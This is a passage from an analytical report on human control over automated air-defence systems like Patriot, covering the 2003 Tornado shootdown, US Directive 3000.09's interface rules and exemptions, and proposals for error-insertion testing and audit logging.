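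The effect may not last through a 12-hour watch or hold for failures as rare as Patriot's. But the method is easy to try. During quiet hours, an operator could identify tracks by hand while the software labelled them too, with its labels hidden, and the console could then show where the two disagreed. The operator would get practice with real traffic, and the unit would build the kind of record of wrong labels that is missing for 2003.

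Operators can become confused about who is doing what. When Drzymala and colleagues asked about losing track of the system's mode, some soldiers dismissed the problem because training covered it. Others thought it could end in fratricide. For example, an operator may change a setting and then fail to return to the correct mode. The director who ordered launchers to ready in April 2003 had lost track of the mode even though it had not changed. If the software can move jobs between the operator and the computer by itself, operators must also remember who has each job. The most dangerous result is a track that each leaves to the other.

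The software would also need a way to tell when people are overloaded. The last TADMUS experiment used an eye tracker to estimate an officer's mental effort from changes in pupil size. A system could use such a signal to decide when to step in, but high effort does not always mean overload. An officer working hard on one doubtful track may be doing exactly what the situation requires. The system might then help by taking away the other tracks, but not that one.

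Taking work back from the software also uses time. A crew with 30 seconds to judge a threat could lose half of that time working out which tasks it has just been given. The software should therefore return work only between attacks, one whole function at a time, and only after an operator has accepted it. While a person has a function, the console should show that person's name beside it.

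## What rules on human control require of the interface

Manufacturers build mainly the displays and controls that a rule or contract requires. The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers both weapons that select their own targets and weapons that automate only part of the work, so it applies to Patriot in both of its modes.

The wording discussed here took effect on 25 January 2023 and may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. Any newer version would be on the Pentagon's directives website. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary about the risk to American and allied troops. He asked what safeguards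 there would be if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' use of their own judgement.

### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The central requirement is that a weapon must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" has no agreed definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats at the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on where and how a weapon is used.

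The directive is more specific about the interface, which must:

- be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by showing which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform;
- provide transparent feedback on system status;
- provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating system functions.

The 2012 edition of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* called for "traceable" feedback, where the later edition calls for "transparent" feedback. Neither edition defines its term, but the two terms suggest different screens. A light that shows IFF is working would be transparent. Traceable feedback might also let an operator follow a "hostile" label back to the unanswered query behind it.

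The 2023 text requires technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain. Those people could be engineers or investigators. A manufacturer might therefore comply by giving an engineer a detailed log the next morning, even if the operator saw only a red symbol.

The first requirement for the interface would have helped in April 2003, when a director ordered launchers to ready without realising that the batteries would then fire. The directive would have done less for the Tornado's crew, because it requires a way to turn a function off but not a way to correct one of its results. A battery could comply by having a switch that disables automatic identification altogether, even if the operator could not correct an individual wrong label.

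| Function | What the wording reaches | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A failed radar should appear in the status feedback | Whether the screen shows areas that no sensor covers |
| Tracking | The same for failed tracking software | Whether an operator can see that a track is doubtful and hold it back |
| Identification | Relevant personnel can explain the software and its data | Whether the operator sees the evidence for a label and can change it |
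| Engagement decision | Human judgement over force, and a clear division of work | How much time the operator gets, and whether the screen shows alternatives |
| Engagement | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or stops or gets further operator input | Whether the crew can see what the seeker is following, or whether the threat survived |

The definitions widen the gap in the middle of the table, because a "semi-autonomous" weapon may find, track, identify and prioritise possible targets by itself, and even choose when to fire, as long as an operator controls which targets it engages. The shot at the Tornado seems to meet that definition, since a crew fired it, even though software had mislabelled the track.

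The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. A command network that labels tracks and passes them to a battery might count as part of the weapon or as separate software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat a software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. That would matter for missile defence because the labels on a crew's screen increasingly come from outside the battery.

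### The exemption for saturation attacks

New autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, the officials verify that the interface meets the directive's three requirements. A missile defence can skip both reviews if an operator supervises it, it targets equipment rather than people, and it defends crewed ships or occupied installations against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The weapon may be far from the installation if a network connects them, but Golden Dome's orbital interceptors would defend a whole country, which probably does not count as the "local defense" that the exemption covers.

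Exempt weapons still have to meet the interface requirements and go through realistic testing, but senior officials outside the programme do not have to review the interface. Patriot's history suggests this review could be useful. In 2006 Army evaluators found that training had not prepared operators for new software, and the request to release the software mostly omitted that finding.

The definition of a supervised weapon sets a stricter condition than the interface rules do. The operator must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A single wrong missile can destroy an airliner, so on a natural reading the operator must be able to stop the first shot. Bertuccelli estimated that a Patriot officer needs at least ten seconds to verify a launch, so an operator with a six-second veto would have to decide whether to use it before finishing that check. If the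 Pentagon read the definition this way, a weapon that leaves too little time for checking would lose its exemption and need senior review. However, "unacceptable" is undefined, and a programme office has an obvious reason to prefer the looser reading.

The deputy defence secretary can waive a required review in cases of urgent military need. US law now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver and to give the reason for the waiver, its expected duration and a description of the weapon, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. A missile defence that qualifies for the exemption from review needs no waiver, so Congress would receive no such notice about it.

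### Law, policy and standards

That notice is binding law, but it covers paperwork rather than displays. The law of war is more relevant to the interface. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires people who decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and it counts defensive fire as an attack. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. What is feasible depends partly on the equipment. A poor display can therefore make the legal duty easier to meet, because an officer who had no way to see that IFF was broken could hardly have checked it.

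The United States may adopt further rules on AI and autonomous weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that a Senate committee has approved some, though committee approval alone does not make them law. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that drafts of the defence act for 2027 address autonomous-weapons policy.

Directive 3000.09 is a policy that Pentagon staff must follow, but the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. It does not bind the CIA (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Compliance is also uncertain. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a congressional watchdog's finding that some Pentagon AI projects do not closely follow the department's AI guidelines. Those guidelines are separate from the directive, but the directive relies on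 the Pentagon's AI principles for much of its detail.

MIL-STD-1472, the US military's human-engineering standard, covers displays, controls, alarms and software in far more detail. Manufacturers have to follow it when a contract requires it. Its 1999 edition, which the Pentagon has since revised, required indicator lights to show how the equipment had responded and not merely the position of a control. That would rule out a battalion console whose mode light showed the last order instead of the battery's actual mode. It also required that a display's failure be immediately apparent. Neither rule would have exposed the error in the Tornado's label, because the display was working and correctly showed the computer's classification. A human-engineering standard mainly ensures that people can read and operate their equipment, not that the information it shows is true.

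Britain, which lost the Tornado's crew, published its own policy on military AI in 2022. The Ministry of Defence opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as open to interpretation as the American one. But the policy also requires designers to give the relevant people ways to understand a system's outputs. An identification label is an output, so the British wording covers identification more clearly than the American "feedback on system status".

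Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but have agreed no binding text. The draft under negotiation in 2025 called for context-appropriate human judgement and control, with measures such as limits on targets, duration and area. It described an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. A battery that waits for an officer's approval to fire would therefore probably fall outside the draft, however much of the identification its software does.

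The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that a growing number of states want autonomous weapons regulated or banned. Agreement has been slow partly because, as Just Security reports, governments still disagree about how to define them.

### Can a human decision be empty?

Bode and Watts think that much of the problem with human control lies outside the usual dispute over whether a person approves the shot. They studied 28 air-defence systems from around the world. Over several decades, designers automated detection, tracking, identification and threat ranking, leaving people to supervise or to approve the last step. The officer at the console therefore judges the situation from a description produced by software. Without the time, knowledge or information to question that description, the officer who presses the button only confirms it. They add that governments have come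 to treat such systems as normal, which lowers the standard of human control those governments accept in newer weapons.

The 28 systems are good evidence that automation of the earlier functions is widespread, but weaker evidence about how much crews can question, because Bode and Watts relied on public descriptions. These reveal more about what a system can do than about how people use it.

In the Tornado shootdown, the label and the crew's check of it both relied on the same missing IFF reply, which makes it hard to dispute the claim that the last decision depends on the earlier ones.

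Officers can escape that dependence in some cases but not others. The captain of USS Sides also worked from computer-generated tracks, yet he judged Iran Air Flight 655 correctly, and the TADMUS decision aid helped expert teams make the same kind of judgment sooner. Automating the earlier functions can leave the officer with no real decision to make at the end, but it doesn't have to. The well-known cases also make this seem more common than it is, because investigators study shootdowns and nobody counts the wrong shots that officers refused.

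The claim about lowered standards is the hardest to test. Directive 3000.09 gives it some support by exempting supervised air defence from special scrutiny.

The opposing view, set out in the British policy, is that requiring approval for every shot can do harm. For example, when a ship is under attack by hypersonic weapons, its defences may have to fire faster than a person could react. People would then exercise control earlier, by designing and testing the defences and setting limits on their use.

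The earlier arithmetic supports the first half of this view. No display could help an officer with one second to judge a threat, and in a large raid missiles get through while engagements wait for approval.

Limits set beforehand can replace an officer's judgement only where the planners can know the relevant facts in advance. They can know where an airliner's corridor runs, but not where a damaged jet will fly. Testing protects people only if somebody acts on the results. An organisation that ignores them has lost human control rather than moved it to an earlier stage. The Army never fully acted on the tests that had exposed Patriot's classification errors.

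On both views, a button that an officer presses without being able to check the shot slows the defence and protects no one. The disagreement is over which approvals are of that kind, and an experiment can settle much of it.

Suppose software proposes 1,000 simulated shots, of which 50 are wrong. An officer who rejects 60 per cent of the wrong shots and 2 per cent of the right ones prevents 30 mistakes and loses 19 good shots. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A second officer, who rejects 5 per cent of both, prevents two or three mistakes and loses about 48 good shots, the result expected from blocking one shot in 20 at random. The second officer's approval is empty in Bode and Watts's sense, even though the officer considered every shot.

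### Testing an interface with known errors

An evaluator can measure this for every function by putting a known error into a simulation, or into a real battery whose launchers cannot fire, and watching what the crew does:

| Function | Inserted error | What the operator must do in time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The radar stops covering one sector | Report the gap before a threat comes through it |
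| Tracking | Two tracks swap labels when the aircraft cross | Put the labels right before the software proposes either as a target |
| Identification | Software takes a jet with a dead transponder for a missile | Change the classification before the last moment to fire |
| Weapon assignment | Someone has entered a town's value as 0.8 instead of 4 | Restore the value before the town loses its interceptor |
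| Permission to fire | A battery is in automatic mode, but the battalion ordered semi-automatic | Correct the mode before anyone makes the launchers ready |
| Guidance | A valid friendly reply arrives five seconds after launch | Abort within the eight seconds left in the earlier example |
| Kill assessment | Software reports a hit on a missile that survived | Fire again while a second intercept is possible |

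The error has to enter the system where it would in real life. If the evaluator only relabels a jet's symbol "missile", the rest of the display will contradict the label and the test will be too easy. A better test feeds the software a descending flight path and no IFF reply, so that the software itself misclassifies the jet. The crew should not know which runs contain errors, and most should contain none, so that the evaluator can also count how many real threats the crew wrongly rejects.

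Each trial records whether the operator noticed the error, whether they corrected it, and whether the correction took effect before the next function did something irreversible. Suppose operators notice 80 per cent of the errors, correct 90 per cent of those they notice, and make half of those corrections in time. Only 36 per cent of the errors are then corrected in time (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5). The separate figures are more useful than the total because they show what to fix. The display needs work if operators don't notice errors, and a control is missing if they notice errors but can't correct them.

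If the crew corrects an error too late, an earlier warning or a quicker control may solve the problem. But if even a practised crew that knows about the error in advance cannot correct it before the deadline, approving each shot offers no protection against that error at that speed. People then have to control the weapon beforehand, and the evaluator should test that control too. For example, the evaluator can give the planners a firing rule that would treat a scheduled airliner as a target and see whether they find the flaw before they switch the rule on. The evaluator can also insert a fault that causes repeated wrong shots and check that the battery stops at its limit.

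Part of the evaluation needs no crew. After a label is corrected, the evaluator can check automatically that the impact point, the priority and the reserved interceptor have all changed on every console. Software can also try every combination of settings. Two firing modes, two launcher settings and a qualifying track that is either present or absent give only eight starting states. In one of them, the combination from April 2003, the command "ready" causes a launch, and the evaluator could check whether the screen warns of this. Directive 3000.09 already mentions a "state transition matrix", a table of how a system can move from one operating state to another, and notes that changes to it may require new tests of the whole system.

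Small tests can make an interface look safer than it is. If operators catch all 30 errors in a test, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 errors without a miss, and more if the same few crews handle them all, since one crew's results tend to be similar.

The directive sets no pass mark. The evaluator and the responsible commander should agree on one before the test, based on the harm each error could cause, because afterwards there will be pressure to accept whatever score the system got. For weapons that do go to senior review, results like these would help make concrete the requirement that programmes have "demonstrated" that the interface permits appropriate judgement.

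### What the system should record

Tests cannot anticipate every failure, so investigators must be able to reconstruct the ones that occur. The directive requires auditable technology and puts the Pentagon's test director in charge of standards for collecting data after fielding. It does not list which data a battery must record.

The most important thing to record is what each operator's screen displayed at each moment. A log of the computer's data alone, such as the one that recorded the correct altitude on Vincennes, cannot show whether a number was on the captain's display, on another console or hidden behind a menu.

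For each track, the record should include the measurements behind it, every change of number or label, the evidence for each label, and the version and settings of the software that produced it. Without the settings, investigators could not repeat the classification to see whether narrower criteria would have changed it. The log also has to include failed operator inputs, such as the message that, according to Eyer, stuck in Gettysburg's computer. If it included only successful inputs, it would look as if the operator had done nothing.

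For each order, the recorder also needs to log who held authority, which mode and limits applied, what the software recommended, who approved it, and when the interceptor confirmed a command. Much of this passes by voice, so the recorder should capture the voice circuits as well.

All of these records must use one accurate clock. Public accounts give 23:25 as the time of both Gettysburg's first launch and the first sign of a mistake aboard the carrier. Because these times are given only to the nearest minute, readers can't tell which event came first, and that order determines whether anyone could have prevented the launch.

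Storage is not a major obstacle. Saving 1,000 bytes about each of 30 tracks ten times a second takes about 26 gigabytes a day. Raw radar signals need much more space, so the system could keep them for a few minutes and save them permanently only when it proposes a target or an operator marks a track as doubtful.

The recorder should only receive data and be unable to interfere with the battery. American commanders feared such interference from Patriot's portable recorders in 1991. A second copy of the data should go to another site, since a successful attack may destroy the first.

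Batteries should also keep these records on days without engagements. Investigators who open the files only after a shootdown will learn how one label went wrong, but not how often the software makes such errors. By comparing a month of ordinary labels with the flights that took place, the Army could calculate Patriot's error rate, which nobody has published, and evaluators would know which errors to insert in the next test.
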